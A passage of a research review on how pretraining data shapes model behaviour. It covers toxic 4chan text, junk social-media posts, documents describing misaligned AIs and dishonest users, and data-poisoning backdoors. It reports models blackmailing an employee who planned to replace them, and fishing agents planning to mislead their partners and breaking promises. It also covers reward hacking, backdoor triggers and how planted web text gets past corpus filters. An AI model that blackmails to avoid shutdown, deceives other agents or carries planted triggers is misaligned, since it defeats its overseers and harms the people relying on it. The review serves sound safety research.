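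| 4chan text | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 31.2% | 31.5% | 32.1% | 32.4% | 32.8% | 31.4% |

The average over eight other benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52% throughout. These scores are low enough that a real loss would be hard to see. A billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens can't do much mathematics or extended reasoning, so the tests can't show whether forum text would harm those abilities in a larger model. But the models got steadily better at telling whether a statement was toxic, as expected from Longpre's results.

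### How far the result can be trusted

The experiment is carefully controlled for its size, but it leaves several other explanations open.

In the main runs, the 4chan models trained on up to 28% more tokens than the clean model. The MMLU comparison corrects for this, but the toxicity comparisons do not. A few billion extra tokens seem unlikely to halve toxicity after DPO. The lack of a control group trained on a harmless forum is a bigger limitation. Posts on 4chan are short, informal and conversational as well as hostile, and C4 contains less of that kind of writing. Models trained on C4 plus posts from a gardening forum would have shown how much of the effect comes from hostility.

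All the toxicity scores come from Perspective API, which is better at detecting insults than polite prejudice. Steering a model away from the features Perspective responds to could lower its scores without an equal improvement in how acceptable people find its output. Nonsense would also get low toxicity scores, which is a particular concern for the strongly steered models.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model. Nobody can list or count all the concepts in a real language model, so they used probe accuracy there instead. But a probe can become more accurate without the concept becoming less entangled with others. The mechanism also doesn't explain why steered toxicity rises again above 10%. Perhaps the model's tendency to write like 4chan eventually outweighs the benefit of representing toxicity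 clearly.

Scale could change the result in either direction. Recent open models train on about a thousand times as many tokens as the clean Olmo model, which trained on 20 billion. If only 0.1% of a 20-trillion-token corpus were toxic, the model would still train on 20 billion toxic tokens. It might learn a clear concept of toxicity from those alone, and adding forum text would then help little. Larger models also have more dimensions, which leaves more room for rare concepts, but they have more concepts to fit in.

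The result also may not apply to deception or power-seeking. Toxicity is usually visible in the wording, so developers can find a direction for it by training a probe on labelled sentences. Lies are much harder to label, so it is less clear what direction a developer would steer along. Li and colleagues leave other traits to future work.

Finally, the benefit depends on someone applying steering or DPO. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch the steering off, which leaves a model more toxic than the model trained without 4chan data. The paper includes no test of whether further training could undo DPO in the 4chan models.

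#### The search for a larger test

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the experiment with raw forum text in a larger model. In the closest study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, about 30 times as much text as Li's clean model had.

One of the paper's models trained only on text that a classifier had rated safe. Others also received rewritten versions of harmful web pages, starting at the beginning of pretraining, 20% of the way through, or 60% of the way through. A language model rewrote these pages to keep the useful facts and explain the danger, and turned the worst pages into examples of someone refusing a request. Before any post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to comply with harmful prompts. The safest models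 were those that started receiving the rewritten pages 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining.

This agrees with Li's claim that a model shielded from harmful material is not necessarily the safest. But the rewritten pages also contained refusals and warnings, which raw 4chan posts lack, and these alone could explain the improvement.

### Forum text added after pretraining

A developer can also train a finished model further on forum posts. The best-known example is GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released in June 2022. According to Mellor (2022), in *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'*, Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on 134.5 million posts from three and a half years of 4chan's /pol/ board.

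The model copied the board well. Kilcher used bots to post its output on /pol/ more than 30,000 times in a few days, without telling the users. The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine, reports that people downloaded the model over 1,400 times before the hosting site Hugging Face blocked access to it. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers later signed a statement condemning its deployment.

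Kilcher noted that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that asks about common misconceptions, such as popular health myths. This probably doesn't mean that 4chan, a notorious source of conspiracy theories, made the model more truthful. On the multiple-choice version, as The Gradient points out, all three models did worse than random guessing because they had learned the misconceptions from human writing. Training on 4chan probably made GPT-J forget some of them and answer more randomly, which brought its score closer to chance. Training on random strings could have had the same effect.

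A more recent model fits this explanation. frzr-labs, a developer on Hugging Face, took Qwen 2.5 7B, a much stronger model than GPT-J, and continued its pretraining on more than two million threads from the same collection of /pol/ posts. The resulting model, Yotsuba, did worse than Qwen 2.5 7B on most tests.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Yotsuba |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.3 | 72.4 |
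| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 56.3 | 48.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.8 | 75.9 |
| Harder mathematics (Minerva) | 36.3 | 27.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| Preference for stereotyped sentences (CrowS-Pairs) | 66.5 | 68.9 |

Qwen knew some of the answers on TruthfulQA before it was trained on /pol/, and its score fell afterward. frzr-labs suggests that conspiracy theories and satire made the model worse at choosing facts. That may be right, but the score for harder mathematics fell slightly further, and false claims on /pol/ are unlikely to explain that. Models often forget skills when they train for a long time on text that doesn't use them. Many of the threads also make no sense without their images, which the training data left out. Without a second copy of Qwen trained on equally informal but harmless text, nobody can say how much of the damage came from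 the board's content.

#### Junk posts from X

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models suffer something like "brain rot", a popular name for the supposed effect of too much trivial online content on people. They compared junk posts from X, formerly Twitter, with control posts, and defined junk in two ways. The first definition was based on engagement. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, shares and replies, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The second was based on content. GPT-4o mini separated sensational or superficial posts from better ones, and its labels agreed with human judgments 76% of the time.

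The researchers continued pretraining four finished assistant models on either junk or control posts, then gave each a short round of instruction training. The engagement experiment used only about 1.2 million tokens. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The original model also received the extra instruction training, so the three columns are comparable.

| Measure | Original | After control posts | After junk posts |
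|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding and combining facts in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions (AdvBench) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |

The personality scores come from a multiple-choice test in which the model decides what to do in everyday situations. They measure what kinds of answers it tends to choose, and needn't reflect anything like a human personality. They were also unstable. The psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on the control posts, so about half of the score's total increase did not come from junk. When the team defined junk by content, the model trained on a mix with 80% junk scored 9.3 for psychopathy, lower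 than the 25.8 for the model trained on no junk.

The losses in reasoning are more convincing, because they grew with the share of junk when junk was defined by engagement. The science score was 72.1 with no junk, 71.2 with 20%, 69.3 with 50%, 64.1 with 80% and 57.2 with 100%. When junk was defined by content, there was no loss until the data was entirely junk.

After training on high-engagement junk, 84% of the model's failures came from answering straight away instead of working through the problem, as one would expect from a model just trained on very short posts. To find out which property of the posts did the damage, Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with posts selected by length alone or popularity alone. Short posts raised the risk of following harmful instructions by 28.6 points, compared with 6.4 for popular ones. Popular posts did more harm to reasoning, lowering scores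 by 16.6 points compared with 10.0 for short ones. Something about popular posts besides their length evidently harms reasoning, but the experiment doesn't identify what it is.

Further training repaired only part of the damage. After instruction training on 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, the model still scored 17.3 points below the original on the science questions and 9 points below on long texts. The team used general instructions and did not try data aimed at restoring reasoning, so a better repair may be possible.

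The study sorted posts by length and popularity, not hostility, so a cheerful joke with 10,000 likes counted as junk and an abusive rant that nobody shared could count as control text. It therefore shows that a small amount of short, popular text can harm a finished model, but it doesn't show whether hostile text does.

### Amount, stage and later training

Differences in how the models were trained can explain the seemingly contradictory results of the 4chan and brain-rot experiments. Li's best models trained on roughly two billion tokens of 4chan, more than a thousand times as much as the junk that harmed Llama, but those tokens were mixed with nine or ten times as much ordinary text throughout pretraining. Llama had already been trained as an assistant when it was trained on X posts alone, with only a brief round of instruction training afterward to undo the harm.

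Mixing probably matters because it lets a model learn which style belongs in which context. Mohri and colleagues tested this with much worse text than 4chan. They added documents with their words in random order to a sample of Common Crawl and trained models from scratch on the mixture. The added text hurt a model with 15 million parameters. Models with 330 million parameters and enough training did better with the scrambled documents than without them, even in some mixtures that contained more scrambled than normal text. The larger models could apparently separate the two kinds of text and still learn which words tend to occur together. Mohri and colleagues warn that text that looks like good writing but contains false claims could be more harmful, because a model can't easily set it apart. Posts from /pol/ are usually easy to recognise by their style, whatever they claim.

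Forum text may be riskier at the end of pretraining than at the beginning. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that the final pretraining data affects how a model responds to later training, beyond supervised fine-tuning. No one has yet tested whether the benefit remains when the same 4chan posts appear in midtraining instead of at the start of pretraining. Until someone does, a developer who keeps hostile text has better reason to spread it through the early pretraining data than to leave it in the final mix.

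Whether text from hostile forums is worth including depends on what happens to the model after pretraining. Filtering it out makes sense if the base model will be used directly, because without further training or steering, every model trained on up to 20% 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained on clean data. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the gain from including it is too small to justify much risk. Preference training or steering can make the text useful, especially for a model that has to recognise abuse.

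Few developers would need to add 4chan. In the version of C4 that Longpre and colleagues used, which had not been filtered with the usual word list, about 5% of the text came from documents with toxicity scores above 0.9, and about 14% from documents above 0.7. These documents are milder and more varied than /pol/, so the percentages aren't directly comparable to Li's. Even so, a developer can probably test most of the idea by loosening an existing toxicity filter, training a few small models at different thresholds, and measuring their toxicity after post-training instead of before it.

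## Do descriptions of misbehaving AIs or dishonest users change how a model behaves?

Descriptions of misbehaving AIs can make a small model choose misbehaviour more often on tests that resemble the descriptions, and descriptions of well-behaved AIs reduce it by more. When OpenAI tried the same documents on a more capable model, the difference between the effects of good and bad examples mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. Descriptions of dishonest users have made finished models more suspicious and less cooperative, but no published experiment appears to have tested such descriptions in pretraining.

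### How a description could become behaviour

AI safety researchers call a model misaligned if it acts against its developers' intentions, for example by lying to them or resisting shutdown. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that models become misaligned partly because their training data describes misaligned AIs.

A base model learns how different kinds of characters tend to behave in text, so it gives a high probability to threats from a gangster and to sympathy from a nurse. Post-training then teaches it to write as an AI assistant, and many developers also begin each conversation with an instruction such as "You are an AI assistant". If the AIs in its pretraining data mostly deceive people and seize power, the model may give those actions a higher probability when it writes as an AI.

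The hypothesis assumes that learning about a kind of agent can lead a model to act like one. A model could learn that AIs in films turn on their makers and use this only to answer questions about films. To affect its behaviour, the pattern has to carry over to conversations that never mention films. Researchers call this out-of-context learning. For example, a corpus might contain articles saying that a fictional assistant named Orla always answers in rhyme, but none of Orla's answers. A model trained on that corpus would show out-of-context learning if it answered in rhyme when told that it is Orla.

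### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on web text that differed only in what it contained about AI. For the filtered model, they used a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of pretraining documents. Some terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "large language models", were enough to remove a document, while others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". The team designed the list to catch all of 230 hand-labelled documents about AIs or similar beings in conflict with humans, and accepted many false positives, such as a news report about a public discussion of military AI ethics. The filter therefore removed much neutral and favourable writing about AI as well as hostile writing.

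The added text consisted of about 15 million documents written by language models. For each of 2,671 of its test questions, the team generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose the misaligned action, and about as many in which an AI chose the aligned one. The documents explained why the AI did not choose the other action, and made up about 1% of the training tokens. Another 1,503 questions, drawn from an AI safety textbook, had no matching documents and served as a held-out test.

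All the models then went through the same post-training, which combined supervised fine-tuning with DPO and included some safety examples. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. "Late" documents were added during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it.

| Training text | Base model: main questions | Base model: held-out questions | After post-training: main | After post-training: held-out |
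|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad examples in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Bad examples after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Good examples in midtraining | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Good examples after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

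The base models' results mostly fit the hypothesis. Removing text about AI lowered misalignment on both sets of questions, and training on examples of good AIs lowered it much further. Examples of bad AIs spread through training had a weaker effect, raising misalignment by six points on the main questions and not at all on the held-out ones, perhaps because the corpus already contained plenty of such examples.

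Post-training reduced the benefit of filtering from 14 points to four on the main questions. The benefit was larger, about ten points, when the prompt told the models that they were AI assistants. This fits the idea that the label "AI" leads a model to draw on what it has learned about AIs.

#### Why bad examples sometimes helped

The model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining was less misaligned than the unfiltered one, at 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may resemble the 4chan result, in which early exposure to toxic text made toxicity easier to suppress later. But the models that trained on bad examples only late in training were more misaligned than the unfiltered one, at 45% and 46%. Timing may not be the only reason for the difference, since the first model also trained on about ten times as many bad documents.

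That model's misalignment had fallen sharply early in midtraining, before any post-training, although the share of bad documents had not changed. The team found no explanation. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the team trained only one of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the result. The result is not strong enough evidence to justify adding stories about scheming AIs to training data.

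#### How far the good examples reached

Good examples worked almost as well when added late in training as when added early. The finished model was at 15% after training on 500 million tokens of them following midtraining, close to the 13% for a model that had trained on about ten times as many from the start. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model without repeating its pretraining.

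This training also lowered the average score on seven capability tests by two to four percentage points. The benefit remained after a further 730 million tokens of harmless training on coding and multiple-choice questions, but it did not reliably protect against emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad medical, financial or sporting advice, the models trained on good examples became broadly misaligned, like the others.

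The drop from 45% to 9% probably overstates how much a model's behavior would improve in actual use, because so many of the added documents closely resembled the test questions. The held-out results show that the effect extended to new scenarios, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions. Both sets also offered a choice between two described actions, so they don't test what a model does when it isn't given options.

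Ordinary improvements in training may achieve much of the same gain, as results from other models in the same comparison suggest. OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, two open models of similar size, were not trained on this team's documents but chose the misaligned option on only 17% and 15% of the main questions. They were also much more capable, averaging 64% and 66% on the seven capability tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model.

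The team also tried adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these had far less effect than the documents about high-stakes decisions. The team suggests that many of the tokens in fiction go to plot and scenery, or that a model of this size can't generalise from a loyal companion in a novel to an AI facing shutdown. The documents about high-stakes decisions also had the advantage of resembling the test.

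### OpenAI's test on a more capable model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. Researchers made three versions of one pretrained model. They trained one on about 340 million tokens of good examples and another on the same amount of bad examples, and gave the third no extra documents.

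All three models then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training so it would not hide the effect of the documents. In every test, the models reasoned in writing before they answered or acted.

On the multiple-choice questions from the original experiment, the version with good examples was the most aligned and the version with bad examples the least, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the held-out questions. All three versions chose the aligned option much more often than the original models had.

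The order did not hold in seven chat tests. These included real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw deceptive replies, and a fictional scenario in which the model can blackmail someone who plans to replace it. On five of the tests, good and bad examples led to similar scores. Good examples worked better on the blackmail test, and bad ones worked better on a test of concern for human well-being. On every test, both versions did at least as well as the version with no extra documents.

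In the last group of tests, the models acted as agents. Some tasks gave them a chance to break rules secretly, and others were coding problems they could pass only by cheating. Averaged over these tests, the three versions did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that documents showing either good or bad AI behaviour may make alignment failures more salient to a model, and so help it learn good behaviour more efficiently in later training. This would explain why bad examples did no harm in the chat tests. A less welcome possibility is that the documents taught the models to recognise safety tests and behave well because they were being tested. The researchers did not check for this.

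### Why the two experiments differ

Both teams found an effect on the same multiple-choice questions, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Tice and colleagues did not test their models as agents, because the models were too weak. The simplest explanation is that the documents mainly change behaviour in situations like those they describe. The smaller effect on OpenAI's held-out questions supports this.

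Differences in later training probably also matter. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that linked being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40% for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs. The comparison was uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens. But the difference in scores disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. OpenAI's reinforcement learning could have similarly weakened the effect of its documents.

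Another possibility is that documents mainly affect a model by changing what it learns from later alignment training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification, a developer's written account of how its model should behave. Models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the specification in the documents. OpenAI's models received no alignment training, which made the experiment cleaner but may have hidden a benefit of the documents.

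The amount of text is a weaker explanation, because OpenAI used 340 million tokens and 500 million had a very large effect on the smaller base models. But the same amount might have less effect on a model pretrained on far more text, and OpenAI has not published how much text its model had trained on. OpenAI's model also had less room to improve, because it already chose the aligned option more often without any extra documents.

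No one has tested any of these explanations directly. That would mean training one capable model on the documents, varying whether its later training includes safety examples, and running the same agent tests on each version.

### Descriptions of dishonest users

A corpus also describes the people who use AI. Companies publish reports on how customers use their assistants and on fraud and other misuse, and much of this writing will end up in later training data. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested whether such descriptions change how a model treats people.

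They used 1,625 everyday uses of AI, such as a researcher asking for help with a literature review, to generate four matched sets of about 12,000 documents. The tasks were the same in each set, but the users' motives differed. In the prosocial set, most users want to help others, so the researcher makes findings easier for colleagues to use. In the antisocial set, most want to exploit others, so the researcher leaves out contrary evidence to mislead funders. In the other two sets, users pursue legitimate personal goals or just want to finish the task.

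The team fine-tuned models already trained as assistants, mainly Qwen3-32B, on each set. The experiment therefore shows what such text can do at the end of training, when little or no further training follows to dilute its effect. The same text could have a much weaker effect in pretraining.

#### Trust and suspicion

The team first measured trust with a game. The model has $10 and can send any whole-dollar amount of it to another player, who receives three times that amount and may return some. When they had no record of the other player's behaviour, antisocial models expected less money back than prosocial models and sent less to people and to users of AI assistants. After seeing ten past exchanges in which the other player had returned little, prosocial models still sent $4.30 on average, while antisocial models sent $0.08.

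When a random device with the same poor record controlled the return, antisocial models sent $7.19, so their reluctance was specific to people. With no record, both kinds of model sent more than the original Qwen did, which shows that antisocial training did not lower every measure of trust. In a second model, OLMo 3.1 32B, however, antisocial training lowered the amount sent from $2.30 to $1.10.

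The models also judged users' intentions. The antisocial model attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. Despite this suspicion, it gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did, and slightly less with harmless ones. Antisocial training also lowered the model's alignment rating on standard test prompts and raised its scores for traits such as Machiavellianism.

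#### Sharing a lake

The clearest change in behaviour came from a simulation in which five agents fish from a lake holding 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately and then discuss them. The remaining stock doubles, up to a maximum of 100 tons, so if each agent takes ten, the remaining 50 grow back to 100.

Five copies of the original model sustained the lake for the full 12 months. With one prosocial agent among them, 14 of 15 groups did so. With one antisocial agent, none did, and the groups lasted 3.7 months on average. The antisocial agent took about 23 tons in the first month. In every run, its private notes for that month included a plan to mislead the others. It later broke its promise in 82% of the months that followed one.

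The documents described exploitative users rather than exploitative AIs, yet the model began to exploit others. It may have imitated the people in the documents, or it may have expected the other agents to cheat and tried to exploit them first. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. A control set that left out descriptions of how AI assistants behave also led to collapse in every group, so stories about bad assistants probably weren't the cause.

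Kumar and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on the misaligned-AI documents from the earlier pretraining experiment. This time the model rarely endorsed the claim that users are exploitative, and it hardly ever planned in its private notes to mislead anyone. Even so, ten of the 15 groups that included it failed to reach month 12. Documents about misaligned AIs can evidently affect an agent when little training follows them, although some of the overfishing may have been due to poor play. Fine-tuning on documents made the models worse at following the simulation's format, and groups of only prosocial agents sustained the fish stock in just six of 15 runs.

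#### How much text it takes

The team mixed antisocial documents with ordinary web text to test whether a small share of them would matter. When the antisocial documents made up 1% of the tokens, the model endorsed the antisocial view of users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone.

This result concerns the beliefs the model stated, and its behaviour did not follow the same curve. It also comes from a short fine-tuning run in which every antisocial document supported the same claim. In a real corpus, reports of fraud are mixed with many more accounts of people asking for recipes or homework help. The finding is a reason to check how a corpus portrays users, especially in the last stages of training, but it does not establish a threshold for deleting reports of misuse.

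### Teaching Claude how an AI should behave

Anthropic has used similar documents on its commercial models. In 2025, it found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. In one scenario, a model working as an email agent learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the behaviour came largely from a gap in safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat and did not cover agents using tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs, probably from science fiction. As evidence, they report that the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

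That evidence fits self-fulfilling misalignment but doesn't establish it. Safety training tied to the name Claude would produce the same pattern, wherever the underlying behaviour came from. The team did not test the hypothesis by pretraining a model without science fiction.

Training on new documents did reduce blackmail. The documents included text about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, and stories about AIs behaving admirably. With a large set of them, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail and many concerned ordinary difficult conversations. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

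Fiction worked better here than it had in the 6.9-billion-parameter models. Anthropic's stories described the reasons behind a character's decisions, and its models were more capable. The tests were also dramatic stories, so fiction may have resembled them unusually closely. OpenAI's results are consistent with this, since blackmail was the only chat test on which good examples clearly worked better than bad ones.

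The type of example also affected how well the training generalised. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on test-like scenarios in which the assistant declined to do wrong. This lowered misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to only 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. But training on test-like scenarios did not carry over to separate audits of the model's behaviour. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a user facing a dilemma, worked as well on the tests and better on the audits.

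Later experience at the same company has been less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These remarks cover much more than training on documents, but they are consistent with OpenAI's finding that a model can improve on tests like its training data without improving elsewhere.

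### Should developers remove AI safety writing?

Some people in AI safety want developers to remove most of the field's writing from pretraining data, along with hostile stories about AI and much general discussion of AI.

Part of their case is that pretraining data may affect how a model tends to behave. During post-training, a model is told repeatedly that it is an AI, so they expect it to draw on the descriptions of AIs in its pretraining data. They also doubt that later training fully removes what a model learned first. Changing the data costs little compared with training a leading model, so even a small reduction in risk might be worth it.

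A separate argument for filtering is that it could limit a model's ability to deceive its overseers. To do so reliably, a model would need to know how they test it, what behaviour they look for and how they inspect its internal activations, which would be hard to work out without the research papers and forum posts that explain it. Removing a few specialised websites would take out much of this material but only a tiny share of the corpus.

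Filtering has kept narrow technical knowledge out of small models, so the capability argument is plausible. But filtering out weapons knowledge didn't work when the prompt supplied the missing facts, and an agent with web access could similarly look up a paper on monitoring.

Critics of removal reply that a model needs this writing to learn which actions people consider wrong for an AI. Their main example is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A model that had never trained on discussions of reward hacking might try it less often at first. But if it found a hack by accident during reinforcement learning, it would have less context for recognising that hacking was wrong, and being rewarded for it might make the model's behaviour worse in general.

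Removal would also make models less useful for safety research and for advising governments or the public about AI risks. One proposed solution is to pretrain without the material, test the model, and add the research later to a closely monitored version for specialists. This would keep the knowledge away from most models, but it would put text about misaligned AIs at the end of training, where bad examples did the most harm in the 6.9-billion-parameter models.

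Some critics think the approach misses the main danger. They argue that a capable system with its own goals could work out that power and secrecy would help it, whatever it had trained on, and that it would also learn about deception from writing about people. Supporters answer that they want to avoid training a model to expect deception from AIs in particular, not to keep it from knowing that deception exists.

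Experiments with today's models can test that narrower claim, but they can't show what a far more capable system would work out for itself.

Tice and colleagues favour adding examples of good AI behaviour over filtering, because the examples lowered misalignment in base models to 9% and filtering lowered it only to 31%. Doing both lowered it to 4%, but the extra benefit largely disappeared after post-training. They judge that benefit too small to justify the work of filtering and the risk of losing useful text. The added examples often describe an AI considering a misaligned action and rejecting it, which gives a model some of the context that critics of removal want to keep. They still see a case for removing some material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. Another option is to keep a harmful document and add a reflection on what is wrong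 with it.

The comparison between 9% and 31% is uneven because the good documents matched the test questions, while the filter was a blunt blocklist that removed neutral news about AI as well as stories of murderous robots. The experiment also did not separately measure the effect of AI safety writing, which is only a small part of what the blocklist removed. A direct test would remove only that writing, then measure both how the model behaves and how well it recognises misconduct by another AI.

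## How much can an attacker change by planting text on the web?

An attacker who gets a few hundred documents into a corpus can teach a small model to react in a fixed way to a rare phrase. Nobody knows how many documents it would take to change what a model says about a subject that thousands of other sites cover. Chatbots sometimes repeat propaganda from sites apparently built to influence them, but the evidence suggests that this happens more because of live web search than because of training.

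In most data poisoning experiments, researchers plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. In others, they try to change what the model tells all users, for example by making it favour one brand over another.

### How planted text gets into a corpus

Anyone can publish a website, edit Wikipedia or comment on someone else's page, and crawlers collect that text along with everything else. Most of it never reaches a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a stranger's comments would get through. They replaced the existing comments on saved Common Crawl pages with their own text, without posting anything on live sites, and ran the pages through the open pipeline behind Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3. Each share in the table is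 a share of what passed the previous step.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The extractor keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the cleaning rules | 28.8% |
| The page passes the language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All five steps | 0.13% |

That is about one page in 750, which is small but about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3's documents (0.067%). At this rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the corpus would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. The real number could be higher, because many sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show. Other developers' pipelines may be stricter or looser than this one.

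Common Crawl excludes some planted text by accident. It saves a page's original code without running its scripts, so it misses the text of most advertisements, which load later.

### Which effects survive post-training

Planting text in the corpus is only useful to an attacker if the effect survives post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, using models of five sizes, from 604 million to seven billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted, then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO on clean data. They tested four effects, each in separate models.

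| Intended effect | Trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply with gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of replies |
| Repeat private instructions from the prompt | Yes | Survived, most clearly in larger models |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase |
| Favour one product, or one false fact, in comparisons | No | Survived as a consistent bias |

The one attack that failed did so because the models had never learned to give coherent harmful answers after the trigger, not because safety training had removed that behavior. A more capable model, or one trained on more planted text, might learn to give them.

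Without the trigger, the models with the gibberish backdoor wrote as well as clean ones, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. It also survived when planted text made up only 0.001% of the data, or one million tokens.

Two experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues planted text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When planted text made up 0.1% of the data, the base models chose the favoured company about 19 percentage points more often than models trained without it, whatever their size. Fine-tuning on clean conversations cut this to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues found that a planted behaviour survived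 the full training of an AI agent in models of up to four billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

The difference may come from the trigger. Ordinary conversation data contains many examples of even-handed answers, which could weaken a bias, but it almost never contains a trigger. No one has tested this explanation, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern with size for most of their effects.

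### The 250-document result

An attacker would have to plant 15 billion tokens to supply 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. If an attack's success depends on the share of planted text, large models are fairly safe because their corpora are so big.

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, two billion, seven billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice as much clean text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

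The attack aimed to make models write gibberish after a trigger. The team compared the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 planted documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

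The team planted a second behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming the training of an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had trained on, and hardly on their share of the training data.

These are narrow effects. Making a model produce gibberish when it sees a trigger is about the simplest thing an attacker could want, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it in a base model. They did not put these models through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would affect a finished assistant. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, a small fraction of what leading models train on. In its account of the study, Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure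 code.

The number 250 may also matter less to attackers than it seems. Anthropic points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page they control into the corpus. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

### Why more clean text may not dilute it

A likely explanation is that each planted document makes gibberish more probable after the trigger, and ordinary documents do little to reverse that, however many there are, because they don't contain the trigger. Still, the German backdoor slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may partly offset the dilution.

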